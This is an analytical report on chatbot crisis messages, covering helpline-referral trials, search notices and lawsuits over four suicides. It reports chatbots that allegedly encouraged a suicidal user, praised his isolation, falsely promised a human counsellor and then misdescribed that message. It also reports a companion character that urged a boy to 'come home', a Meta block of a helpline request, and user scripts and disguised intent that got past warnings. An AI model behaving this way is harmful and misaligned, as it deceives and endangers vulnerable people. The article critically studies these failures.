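Everyone it flagged saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. In the ordinary version, they then continued using the app. In the experimental version, Koko's bot asked, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Only 21.8 per cent answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of reasons for holding back, and tapping one showed a few sentences about that worry.

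| Reason for not using the services | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| They only wanted to chat | 53.1% |
| They feared a call to the police | 42.5% |
| They felt their thoughts were too intense to share | 30.7% |
| They distrusted professionals | 19.7% |
| They had no phone | 13.7% |

Five hours later, Koko sent a survey asking whether the person had tried any of the services. Among those who replied, 48.9 per cent of the experimental group said yes, compared with 39.8 per cent of the others. Jaroszewski and colleagues report this as a 23 per cent increase. The absolute difference is nine percentage points, or one extra person who said they had tried a service for every 11 who replied in the experimental group.

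The figure is based on replies from only 652 of the 1,580 people. If everyone who didn't reply had used nothing, the rates would drop to 20.5 and 16.1 per cent, and there would be one extra contact for every 23 people. People at high risk were slightly less likely to reply, though that difference could be due to chance.

Some people had told Koko that the system was wrong and they were not in crisis. Of those who answered the survey, 40.7 per cent still said they had used a crisis service, about the same as everybody else. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of them had denied a real crisis. Or people may have counted opening a link as "trying" a service. If so, fewer than 40 per cent of the ordinary group reached a counsellor, although the gap between the groups may still be real.

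The trial can't show which part of the exchange worked. It may have been the information about each worry, or the question alone. Neither the reason a person tapped nor the number of reasons they read about predicted whether they used a service. Morris co-founded the company Koko, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### A Dutch trial with a different result

About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. About 70 per cent score in the severe range, but fewer than 10 per cent go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

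Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people with severe scores who had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. They asked all 1,222 participants why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. Half then saw general advice similar to the website's usual text. The other half saw a message addressing the reason they had given, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The last screen had two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

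The tailored message did not increase clicks. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1 per cent of those who saw it pressed "helpline", compared with 35.7 per cent of those who saw the general advice. The tailored group rated themselves somewhat more likely to make contact later (2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale), but the helpline is anonymous, so nobody could check whether they did so.

This does not necessarily contradict the Koko result, because the two trials compared different things. Koko asked only its intervention group what was holding them back, while the Dutch trial asked both groups and varied only the response to their answers. If the question itself prompts people to reconsider, we would expect an effect in Koko's trial but not in the Dutch one. Timing might also explain the difference, since the Dutch trial counted clicks within minutes and Koko asked people about the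 following hours.

About a third of each Dutch group pressed the button, while few ordinary visitors open the contact page. The participants were study volunteers, so the comparison is rough. But a screen that ends with a plain choice between leaving and getting help costs little to build, and a chatbot company could easily test one.

The most common reason in the Dutch trial was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough." Koko users often felt something similar, but the researchers deliberately left it off the menu because they could not know whether a given person was wrong about it and did not want to seem dismissive. A chatbot that asks follow-up questions could handle this better than a menu, though the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested seldom asked what stood in the way. Therapists seem to ask more readily. In Scholich, Barr and colleagues' (2025) *A Comparison of Responses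 from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists invited people to say more roughly twice as often as chatbots did.

### Notices on search pages

Search engines began adding helpline boxes to the results of suicide-related searches in 2010. Of the features the public has seen for years, these boxes are the most similar to a canned message shown in place of a blocked AI response.

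In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) studied searches in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. At the time, Google showed a helpline notice in all four places, but Bing showed one only in the United States and the United Kingdom. If the notices changed what people searched for next, Google and Bing users in Hong Kong and Taiwan should have behaved differently.

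Google and Bing users did not differ consistently in how often they made another suicide-related search. In Taiwan, 75.5 per cent of Google users did so, compared with 80.1 per cent of Bing users. In Hong Kong the order was reversed, with 75.0 per cent on Google and 69.6 per cent on Bing. Both gaps could easily be due to chance. Cheng and Yom-Tov conclude that the notices do no harm and that any good they do to later searches is small. That is a fair reading, but if a five-point gap could be chance, the comparison can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. The researchers also couldn't see whether anyone called the number in the notice.

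People who saw a larger share of ordinary search results that discouraged suicide, however, were more likely to search for suicide prevention in the next week. This hints that the rest of a chatbot's reply may matter more than the crisis-line box beside it, though these people may have typed different searches to begin with.

A notice can also fail because people don't look at it. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring anything on a page that looks like a banner. The researchers ran an advert for the American suicide hotline for 16 days in 2019. It appeared 16,505 times on searches for suicide-related terms, and people clicked it 664 times and made 101 calls. Google was probably showing its own hotline banner above many of these adverts, in which case some people passed over the banner and called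 the same hotline through the advert below it. But the researchers also cite American reports that search banners have in some instances raised calls to the hotline by 10 per cent.

A second campaign, in Australia, directed people to a website with calming activities, links to services and stories from people who had been suicidal. Apart from a small group who had searched for particular suicide methods, the click rate was lowest among people whose searches openly expressed a wish to die, at 3.5 per cent. It was 6.3 per cent among people already searching for help.

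| Where people saw the offer of help | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koko, list of services only | People who later said they had tried one | 39.8% of those who replied |
| Koko, list plus exchange about obstacles | The same | 48.9% of those who replied |
| Dutch self-test, general advice | Clicks on the helpline button | 35.7% of those who finished |
| Dutch self-test, tailored message | The same | 33.1% of those who finished |
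| American search adverts | Calls to the hotline | 0.6% of the times the advert appeared |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the adverts reached anyone who typed certain words, including students and worried relatives, and one person may have seen the advert several times. But the only row based on calls has by far the lowest figure, so a company that wants to know how many people its crisis message brings to a counsellor should be wary of relying on Koko's 40 per cent.

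### When the number is wrong

A person who decides to call may still find that the number doesn't work in their country. Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) sent 29 chatbots a series of messages, based on the Columbia scale, that indicated a gradually rising risk of suicide. They rated the responses of 15 chatbots as marginal, 14 as inadequate and none as adequate.

Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that 23 of the 29 chatbots tested suggested emergency care, but 18 of those first gave phone numbers for another country. One chatbot answered "I think I will do it" with "It's great to see that you're determined!" Most of the 29 were mental health apps and only five were general assistants, so the totals reflect small apps more than ChatGPT or Gemini. Piotrowski nevertheless told Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental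 Health Crisis* that chatbots could "quickly identify risk and immediately redirect the person to a specialist".

The large companies had trouble with this too. For *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, Hart, who was in London, told several chatbots that he was struggling and having thoughts of hurting himself, and asked for a crisis line number.

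ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave him correct British crisis-line numbers. Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI gave him American ones, though some added a few international numbers or asked where he was. The companion app Replika ignored the disclosure and talked about its own name. It gave British services only when he repeated the request.

Meta AI hard-blocked Hart's request for a helpline, replying, "I can't help you with this request at the moment." When he removed the mention of self-harm, it gave him hotlines, but they were in Florida, on a different continent from him. Meta blamed a technical glitch and fixed it, and Hart got local services when he tried again.

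Ash, the mental health chatbot, gave conflicting information when Hart retested it. Its reply still named the American 988 line, while a pop-up box offered the right British services. Someone in distress would have to work out which to believe.

Hart was a single reporter testing one message in one city, and the companies have changed their products since. The fault is among the easiest to fix. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all tell where he was when he asked. A company can keep a checked list of helplines by country and have the model take numbers from it instead of recalling them. If the app doesn't know the user's country, it can ask before it answers. Ashleigh Golden, chief clinical officer at a health technology company, told Hart that people in acute distress may be unable to sort out a wrong number, and may give up or feel more hopeless. She recommended offering a few local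 options by phone, text and chat, with links the person can tap.

The Koko figures support her point about text. In both groups, more than three times as many people said they had used a text line as said they had used a suicide hotline. A message that gives only a number to call leaves out the option many people would rather use.

### Fear of the police

More than four in ten of the Koko users who were reluctant to use the services said they didn't want the police called. Jaroszewski and colleagues also cite a study in which 40 per cent of suicidal people who did call a crisis line said fear of hospital had been an obstacle. For teenagers, Zuromski and colleagues add the fear that someone will tell their parents.

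Koko addressed the worry about police by telling people that crisis lines send emergency services without the caller's agreement in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. A chatbot could do the same, as long as the figure is current and applies to the line on the screen. It shouldn't promise that police will never come, because someone who called trusting that promise and then had police arrive would be unlikely to trust a helpline again.

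This fear makes it harder to find the right number. A person who is afraid of the police may read "Where are you?" as the first step in sending officers. The chatbot needs only the country, or in some places the region, so it could write, "Which country are you in? I only need it to find the right number." If the app has already used the person's location to choose a helpline, a short note saying so might prevent alarm, though it could also cause some. Nobody seems to have compared including the note with leaving it out.

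### When the company makes the contact

A hand-over removes the step at which most people drop out, because somebody else makes the call. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation in a Generative AI Mental Health Chatbot* followed 650 users of a mental health chatbot for 30 days. Clinicians tried to reach anyone who set off an alert through their chat messages or their answer to a questionnaire item about thoughts of death or self-harm.

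Where the researchers could calculate the delay, the clinicians made half of their first attempts to reach people within seven minutes, and the longest delay was 58 minutes. But they reached only 73 (42 per cent) of the 172 people who set off an alert. Of those 73, 44 already had some mental health support and 18 had none.

These people had joined a study and could expect a clinician to contact them. A general chatbot would probably reach a smaller share, since many of its users have given no phone number or would not answer a call from a stranger. The questionnaire produced 234 of the 284 alerts, and ChatGPT doesn't give its users one. The study shows that a fast human response is possible on a small service, but it doesn't show that the people who were reached did better than the rest.

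A one-tap transfer to a crisis line is somewhere between a referral and this kind of outreach. Zuromski and colleagues say researchers still need to test such transfers, as well as what should happen when no counsellor is free.

### What happens once someone gets through

For people who do contact a crisis service, the evidence of benefit is fairly encouraging for the next few hours and weak after that. Zuromski and colleagues conclude from earlier research that text-based crisis services reduce distress in the short term and that young people find them helpful. They judge that there is not enough evidence to tell whether these services reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour, as is the case for most treatments for suicidal young people.

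The German service krisenchat lets children and young adults write to trained counsellors at any hour by WhatsApp or text message. Kohls, Guenthner and colleagues (2022), in *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults*, found that about one in five users had suicidal thoughts. Of the suicidal users who filled in a feedback survey, 64.7 per cent said the counselling had helped "well" or "very well", almost the same share as among other users.

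That is good news for the people who "just want to chat", because krisenchat lets them chat with a human. But the survey left out anyone whose chat had fewer than 30 messages, so it missed people who gave up early. It also left out users the team thought might be in danger at home, and it measured satisfaction six hours later rather than safety.

Calls to crisis lines sometimes lead to longer-term care. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, includes an American study of 376 people who had called the national lifeline. Of the suicidal or distressed callers who got a referral, 44 per cent went on to use mental health care. People with health insurance and those already in treatment were more likely to do so. Some of the others went without care because of the cost, which on-screen wording cannot change.

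### Why callers can't be compared with everyone else

Comparing people who call crisis lines with people who don't is an unreliable way to find out whether the lines save lives, because the two groups differ before anyone calls. In the United States, most callers are women but most people who die by suicide are men, as *Low validity of Google Trends for behavioral forecasting of national suicide rates* notes. In the Netherlands, men make up about 40 per cent of those who take the 113 self-test but only about 20 per cent of those who use its chat.

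The difference in risk between people who call a crisis line and people who don't can hide a real benefit of calling. Suppose 1,000 people see a crisis number. Of these, 200 are in great danger, with a 10 per cent chance of a suicide attempt in the coming months, and 800 are in less danger, with a 1 per cent chance. Half of the first group and one in eight of the second call, which makes 100 callers from each. If calling halves a person's risk, about 2.8 per cent of callers would still attempt suicide, compared with 2.1 per cent of non-callers. Comparing these rates without accounting for the callers' higher initial risk would make the crisis line look harmful.

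The bias can also make crisis lines look more effective than they are. If callers are mostly people who still have some hope, they would do better than non-callers even if calling did not help. Koko users who said they were very likely to use a service were about 60 per cent more likely to report using one, and they may well have differed in other ways that affect survival.

Studying suicide deaths across a whole country avoids the problem of who chooses to call. The United States introduced the 988 number in July 2022, so researchers can compare deaths before and after. But much else happened in those years, including the end of the pandemic. Comparing states where people used 988 heavily with states where they didn't is somewhat better, though the heavy-use states may also have had more clinics or fewer guns. Even a convincing result would be about the whole service, including its publicity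 and funding, so a chatbot company couldn't use it to work out what its own message adds.

The cleanest method, which Koko used, is to randomise the message rather than the call. The two groups are then alike at the start, and the researchers count everyone in them, whether or not they called.

### Signs, barriers and safety plans

To prevent suicide, authorities put up signs with a helpline number at places where people have repeatedly gone to end their lives, and sometimes install a phone that connects directly. A canned message is much like the sign, because it reaches people at a dangerous moment but leaves them to contact the helpline themselves. A one-tap transfer is more like the phone, because it connects them directly.

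Another approach is to put the means of suicide out of reach, for instance by having a relative lock something away. Cheng and Yom-Tov cite systematic reviews that found this crucial to prevention, and they describe it as restricting access "physically and cognitively". Cognitive access includes information, so a chatbot's refusal to describe a method is itself a form of one of the better-supported kinds of prevention, whatever text the person sees instead.

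A locked cupboard works because the person can't easily get round it while the crisis passes. A chatbot's refusal may delay them less, because they can open another app or a search engine. That gives a company a further reason to care about what the person sees next, since a few minutes' delay is more useful if they stay in the conversation or contact someone.

A third measure is a safety plan, in which the person writes down, usually with a clinician, their own warning signs, what calms them, whom they can contact and how to keep dangerous things out of reach. Clinicians may phone over the following days to see how well the plan is working. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) describes a similar method, crisis response planning, which takes a single session, and reports strong evidence that it reduces suicidal thoughts and behaviour in adults. Gorka, Fuller and colleagues tested a chat-based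 version for young people in *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning*. A feasibility trial checks whether a method is practical and acceptable, and is usually too small to show whether it prevents suicide attempts.

Hard blocks and canned messages do not resemble a safety plan. A safe completion could come closer by helping the person write down two people to contact that night, but it would lack the clinician's judgement and follow-up call. A check-in message the next day might make up for a little of this, if the person has agreed to it and the company has someone to act on a worrying reply.

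### What a crisis-line message can be expected to do

Showing a correct crisis-line number will lead some people to a counsellor they would not otherwise have looked for, and many of those people will feel better for a while. Most people who see the number will not use it that day. It is very easy to show, and no experiment has found that it makes people more likely to harm themselves, though some find it upsetting. This is enough to justify including a local number at every block where suicide might be involved, but not to justify making it the whole response.

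Adding a question about what makes it hard to get in touch is worth trying. The evidence is one positive trial with a poor response rate and another in which intentions changed but clicks did not. The question is also quick to ask and gives the person a reason to write back.

Companies already have, or could collect, most of the data needed to answer the remaining questions. Zuromski and colleagues point out that only the companies can see how many people tap the crisis links in a chatbot. When a response is blocked, a company could randomly show people a local number, the number and a question about obstacles, or a one-tap transfer. A crisis line could then report how many people in each group reached a counsellor, without sharing names. Such a trial would need roughly 500 people in each group to detect a rise as large as Koko's by the usual statistical standards.

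Showing an effect on suicide attempts would take a far larger trial. Suppose that 4 per cent of these people would attempt suicide in the following months, that using a crisis service halves that risk, and that a better message raises use from 40 to 49 per cent, as in the Koko trial. The better message would then lower the attempt rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. To detect that reliably, a trial would need nearly 150,000 people in each group and a way to find out whether they attempted suicide. No university clinic could recruit that many people, but ChatGPT has more than a million users a week who show signs of suicidal thinking.

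Consent would be a serious obstacle to testing crisis messages. Koko's 2019 trial relied on the terms and conditions users accept when they join. In a Motherboard article excerpted on downes.ca, experts called a Koko experiment run without informed consent anything from "distasteful" to "inexcusable". Rob Morris, the company's founder, replied that asking for consent might have discouraged people from taking part. A chatbot company could ask users while they are well whether it may later test different crisis messages on them. It could also include a working crisis-line number in every version, so that nobody gets less help than the law already requires.

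## What users saw in the cases that reached the courts and the press

No chatbot company seems to have published a trial like that. The closest evidence of what people in crisis saw on their screens comes from chat logs that families found after a death. Four deaths have drawn much of the attention. Three of the people used ChatGPT, and the fourth used Character.AI, an app in which people talk with invented characters.

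The evidence is uneven. Zane Shamblin's last conversation is attached to a court filing, with the time of every message. Adam Raine's full chats are under seal, so the public has only his parents' allegations and OpenAI's responses. Sophie Rottenberg's mother gave her daughter's chat log to a reporter. Most of what is known about Sewell Setzer's chats comes from his mother's lawsuit.

### Adam Raine and more than 100 referrals

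Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from southern California, first used ChatGPT for homework and later talked to it about suicide. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and helped him plan.

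According to Fortune (2025), the suit alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. If that is right, a better classifier would not have helped him.

OpenAI answered the complaint in court in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that the referrals pointed to crisis resources and to people he trusted, and that in his last weeks Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people.

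Both sides' numbers could be correct. Together they would mean about one referral for every 12 times ChatGPT mentioned suicide, though the two sides counted different things. A hundred referrals also means that the system kept giving the same kind of advice after it had failed dozens of times to change anything, which makes the number a weaker defence than it sounds. If Adam had already turned to people he trusted, he needed someone to ask what had happened when he did.

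Nobody outside the case can check whether ChatGPT asked. The Decoder reported that OpenAI says the complaint quotes only selected chats, and that the company gave the court the full transcripts under seal. OpenAI's lawyers also say Adam disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

OpenAI also argues in its defence that Adam broke the rules. According to a Guardian report quoted by PC Gamer, the company attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Lawyers often list every possible defence at this stage, so the wording may not mean much. But "unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it has trained its models for these conversations since early 2023. The claim that Adam broke the rules also resembles the policy-violation notice that ChatGPT used to show.

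### What OpenAI admitted in August 2025

OpenAI published its statement on crisis safeguards on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued. It mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming anyone. The company acknowledged in the statement that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and that its classifier sometimes underestimated how severe a message was.

The first weakness fits what the Raines describe, since Adam's conversations ran for months. The second fits less well, because their complaint alleges that the monitoring system flagged him repeatedly. OpenAI did not link either weakness to a particular death.

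OpenAI also said in the statement that GPT-5, which had become ChatGPT's default model that month, gave over 25 per cent fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, the model at issue in the Raine and Shamblin cases. That reduction could still leave nearly three-quarters of the poor responses in place. The company said it was also researching how to make safeguards hold across separate chats, so that ChatGPT would still respond appropriately if someone disclosed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another.

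### The disputed change in the refusal rules

The families also blame a change in OpenAI's rules. *You're not rushing. You're just ready*, a CNN investigation by Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, reports that OpenAI trained the first versions of ChatGPT in 2022 to answer questions about self-harm with "I can't answer that". Later guidelines told the model to help users "feel heard and understood", point them towards support and mention crisis services where relevant.

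The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI weakened its protection when it replaced a refusal with a rule that the model stay in the conversation. OpenAI describes much the same change as a safeguard, in which the model withholds instructions for self-harm and shifts to supportive language. It also denies that its goal is to hold people's attention. The two sides largely agree that the rule changed, but disagree about why and about whether the new rule was safe.

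OpenAI was moving from a hard block towards a safe completion. As written, the later rule is close to what Ni and Yang ask for, and the earlier one would have given Adam the kind of reply that ranked last in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. But a supportive conversation can drift in a way that a bare refusal can't. The model can move a little further from its limits with each reply, until it writes something it would have refused to write at the start.

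The guidelines, as CNN quotes them, also don't specify when listening is no longer enough. Someone who mentions suicide for the two-hundredth time gets the same space to be heard, encouragement and hotline number as someone who mentions it for the first time. It was reasonable to stop refusing, but the new rule needed a next step for people who kept coming back in the same state or a worse one, and it needed testing in long conversations before release. The Shamblins allege that OpenAI cut its safety testing short to get the product out.

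### Zane Shamblin and the human who never came

Zane Shamblin was 23 and had just finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University when he died on 25 July 2025. His parents' *Amended Complaint* (Lanier Law Firm, 2026) alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from his family and to end his life. Kuznia and colleagues read nearly 70 pages of his final chats and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages, and found that ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged him as he discussed suicide.

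According to the complaint, when he first hinted at suicidal thoughts on 2 June, ChatGPT mentioned the 988 line twice in a conversation of almost four hours. Kuznia and colleagues found one of these referrals deep in a long message praising his openness. A month later, ChatGPT offered to help him write a short note to the relatives he had been ignoring. But it also praised him more than once for not answering them.

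In early July, after he wrote about no longer wanting to exist, a new kind of message appeared: "i'm letting a human take over from here". It described this person as trained to support him and told him to "hang tight". When he asked whether ChatGPT could really do that, it replied that it couldn't, and that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy". According to the complaint, it then encouraged him to keep talking to it instead.

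The message appeared again on the night he died. He had been writing to ChatGPT for about four and a half hours and had told it that he meant to end his life. In the last 12 minutes he sent nearly the same farewell seven times. The transcript attached to the complaint records what he saw after each one.

| Time he wrote | What he sent | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 3:59:08 | A farewell | An affectionate goodbye |
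| 4:08:24 | The same farewell, with words that signalled immediate danger | A promise that a human was taking over |
| 4:08:46 | Almost the same again | The promise, with the 988 line by phone, text and web chat |
| 4:09:13 | The farewell with one extra sentence | The promise, no number |
| 4:09:41 | The farewell with a word of thanks | The promise, no number |
| 4:10:17 | The farewell with a short goodbye | The promise, no number |
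| 4:11:08 | The farewell with nothing added | An affectionate goodbye |

All five promises came within two minutes. Less than a minute after the last one, ChatGPT returned to the tone it had used all night and wrote as though he had made his decision. No human joined the chat. The 988 number appeared once that night, and one of the family's lawyers told CNN it was "HIGHLY unlikely" that he had called it, given the timing.

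The first and last farewells in the table are identical except for the opening words, and neither prompted a crisis message. The five between them each had a few words added, which may have made the difference, or the system may have responded partly at random. Either way, a person in obvious danger saw a safety message appear and disappear though his situation hadn't changed. The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health was similarly erratic.

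It isn't clear what produced the promise. The complaint calls it a pop-up and CNN calls it a safety feature, which suggests prewritten text. But prewritten text would normally be the same each time, and the five messages differ in punctuation and only one has a number. The model may have written them itself. If so, its explanation in July that the message appeared automatically could have been invented too. OpenAI's statement to CNN didn't address this. The company said it was reviewing the filings and had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to recognise distress better and guide people towards real-world support.

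### Why a false hand-over is a separate kind of failure

"Sorry, I can't help with that" is cold, but the person who sees it knows that nobody is coming and can look for help elsewhere. A message that falsely says a trained person is about to take over, and asks them to "hang tight", gives them a reason to wait instead of calling 988 or waking a friend. They may spend Whiteside's crucial ten minutes waiting for help that isn't coming.

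The false promise also makes later messages harder to believe. By 25 July, Shamblin had known for about three weeks that it was untrue. Nobody can know what he made of it that night, but he had good reason to disbelieve it, and the only version of the message with a real phone number opened with the same false sentence. If OpenAI had added a genuine transfer during those weeks and announced it in similar words, he might not have believed that either.

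The log can also mislead the company. A reviewer who searched it for crisis responses would find five messages promising a hand-over, all sent within two minutes, and might think the system was working. The reviewer would discover the failure only by looking for records of the promised transfers and finding none.

A language model can write that it is transferring someone to a counsellor even when the app can't do so. The message announcing a transfer should therefore come from the software that makes it, and only after a counsellor has accepted. Until then, an honest message might read: "I can't bring anyone into this chat. You can call or text 988 now, and you can keep writing here while you wait for them to answer." This is less comforting than the promise of a human, but the person can act on it.

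### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The Shamblins want a court to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when suicide or self-harm comes up, and to require reports to emergency contacts when users express suicidal thoughts. If a court ordered only the first measure, users would get a hard block with no hand-over to another person, as would anyone who set off a false alarm. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the family, describes them on its page *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* as the first plaintiffs to allege that OpenAI and its chief executive committed manslaughter.

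Their case and the Raines' are now part of one proceeding in San Francisco. Judge Stephen M. Murphy ordered 13 cases coordinated at the end of January 2026, over the objections of one plaintiffs' lawyer, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share, without deciding who is right.

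The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits by 1 December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, describes families who were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

### Sophie Rottenberg, who told only the chatbot

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died in early February 2025. For months she had confided in a ChatGPT therapist named Harry. Her parents knew she was anxious and depressed, but neither they, her best friend, nor her human therapist knew she was suicidal. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) draws on a log of nearly 1,800 pages.

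ChatGPT recommended 988 to her, though it is unclear whether she contacted the line. ChatGPT had no way to alert anyone else, since OpenAI did not launch its trusted contact feature until May 2026. The feature would also have required her to name someone in advance, and she was hiding her thoughts from everyone she might have named.

In the interview with Frances, Whiteside says that suicidal people share scripts online for setting up an AI therapist called Harry, including an instruction not to refer them to professionals or outside resources. The chatbot should still show the crisis number when given this instruction, because the wish to keep other people out may be part of the crisis. But the person probably has a reason for not wanting a referral, and asking about it would respect them more than obeying the instruction or repeating the number.

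A helpline number was also a poor fit for Rottenberg, who already had a therapist. The most useful next step may have been to tell that therapist what she had told Harry, and a chatbot could have offered to help her write the message.

Laura Reiley, her mother, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That is possible, but Rottenberg might have told nobody even without the chatbot. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that many people feel they can't turn to others because they would be a burden. Chat logs can't show what someone would have told a friend if there had been no chatbot.

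An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the company trains ChatGPT to respond to people at risk by, among other things, "connecting them with local crisis resources such as 988". Usually this means showing them a number. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins University, said that a person who intends to die must "be connected to a human who's trained in suicide risk assessment". A company that uses the same word for a referral and a hand-over can sound as though it offers more than it does.

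Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue. Reiley, a journalist, has written about her daughter's death and campaigns for changes to the industry.

### Sewell Setzer and a pop-up that came later

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking with a Character.AI character. The app had no crisis pop-up at the time, so when he wrote about suicide, he saw only the character's reply. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. Her lawsuit alleges that in their last exchange the character urged him to come home to it.

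Whiteside would put a hard stop on this kind of language. The case is also a strong argument against the view, defended by the founder of Nomi, that a companion should stay in character when a user mentions self-harm. Within a story, "come home" is affectionate, and a companion that stays in character may respond to it that way even when the boy typing it means something else.

When Garcia sued, Character.AI said it had recently added a pop-up that directs people to a suicide prevention line if they type certain phrases about self-harm or suicide. This was a real improvement on showing nothing, but it will miss people who express their intentions in the language of the story. "Coming home" is unlikely to be one of the listed phrases, and to catch it, a system would need to consider the whole conversation.

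Character.AI went much further in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. The ban applies whatever a teenager writes, so it prevents a repeat of Setzer's case on that app, provided the company can tell who is under 18. It also ended the conversations of teenagers who were confiding in a character at the time, and some of them may have moved to another app.

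Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers what its chatbots write. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground at that early stage. Garcia, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 and did not disclose the terms. As a result, no court has ruled on whether an app without a crisis message was defective.

### The four cases side by side

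| Person | What appeared | Did the chat continue? | Did the product bring in a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, ChatGPT | More than 100 referrals, by OpenAI's count | Yes | Neither side has reported that it did |
| Zane Shamblin, ChatGPT | Several referrals from June on; on the last night, five promises of a human, one with the 988 number | Yes, in the same affectionate voice as before | No, according to the complaint |
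| Sophie Rottenberg, ChatGPT | A recommendation to contact 988 | Yes | No, it had no means of doing so |
| Sewell Setzer, Character.AI | No crisis message | Yes, in character | No |

All three ChatGPT users saw a crisis line or advice to seek help, and all three died. These cases can't show how often referrals work. They came to light because someone died, so they include only referrals that failed or came too late. A person who saw the number, called it and felt better has no reason to sue, and a reporter is unlikely to read their log.

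These cases do prove that certain failures are possible, since one clear transcript is enough to show that. Before Shamblin's log became public, a company might have thought it far-fetched that its chatbot would announce a human counsellor who didn't exist, or abandon a crisis message within a minute and say goodbye. Engineers can now check every product for these specific failures.

The 33 lawsuits are probably fewer than the deaths that followed long conversations with ChatGPT, because some families will never look for the chats or will not get past the password. Shamblin's mother found his chats after his roommate suggested looking, and she had to reset his password to read them. Rottenberg's parents learned about Harry months after her death, when her best friend asked to see her laptop.

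Even a full count would not show that ChatGPT caused the deaths. In the United States in 2021, about four people died by suicide for every 1,000 adults who had suicidal thoughts. Roughly 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal thinking on ChatGPT in one week. At the 2021 rate, about 4,700 people in a group that size would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. This estimate is crude because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and OpenAI counts only explicit signs. But with so many people confiding in ChatGPT, some will die by suicide after using it whether it helps, harms or has no effect.

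No one can say whether a different screen would have saved any of these four people either. An earlier 988 message might have helped Shamblin, but he had already seen the number in June. A real hand-over to a person might also have helped. On 17 June, police checked on him at his parents' request, and his parents spoke to him by phone while the officers were there. He withdrew again afterwards, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged this. If the app had ended the chat on his last night, he might have called someone, or he might have been left alone without even the false promise of a hand-over.

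The cases also give a one-sided picture of the choice between stopping and continuing a conversation. In all four, the safety measures did too little. None involves a person who gave up after a hard block, but such a death would be hard to recognise. The log would contain only a disclosure and a short refusal, and a lawyer would find no harmful reply to build a case on.

If the allegations in the Raine and Shamblin cases are true, the limits on the AI's responses failed. The cases are therefore a reason not to assume that limits will keep holding because they held in the first few messages, but they aren't evidence against continuing a conversation within limits.

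## How chatbots behave when they keep talking

Researchers can test whether a chatbot keeps to its limits, without waiting for another death, by sending it prepared messages and scoring the replies. Many of these tests use single messages, which show whether the model's first reply is appropriate but not how a conversation drifts.

### Thirty questions about suicide

Mehrotra, who objected to chatbots that give only a phone number, worked on one of these tests with Ryan McBain of RAND, a non-profit research organisation. The team wrote 30 questions, ranging from requests for statistics to requests for instructions (Petrova, 2025, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*). Thirteen clinicians rated the risk that a direct answer would help someone harm themselves, and the team sorted the questions into five risk levels. It then asked ChatGPT, Claude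 and Gemini each question 100 times each and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies gave specific information or deflected, generalised or refused.

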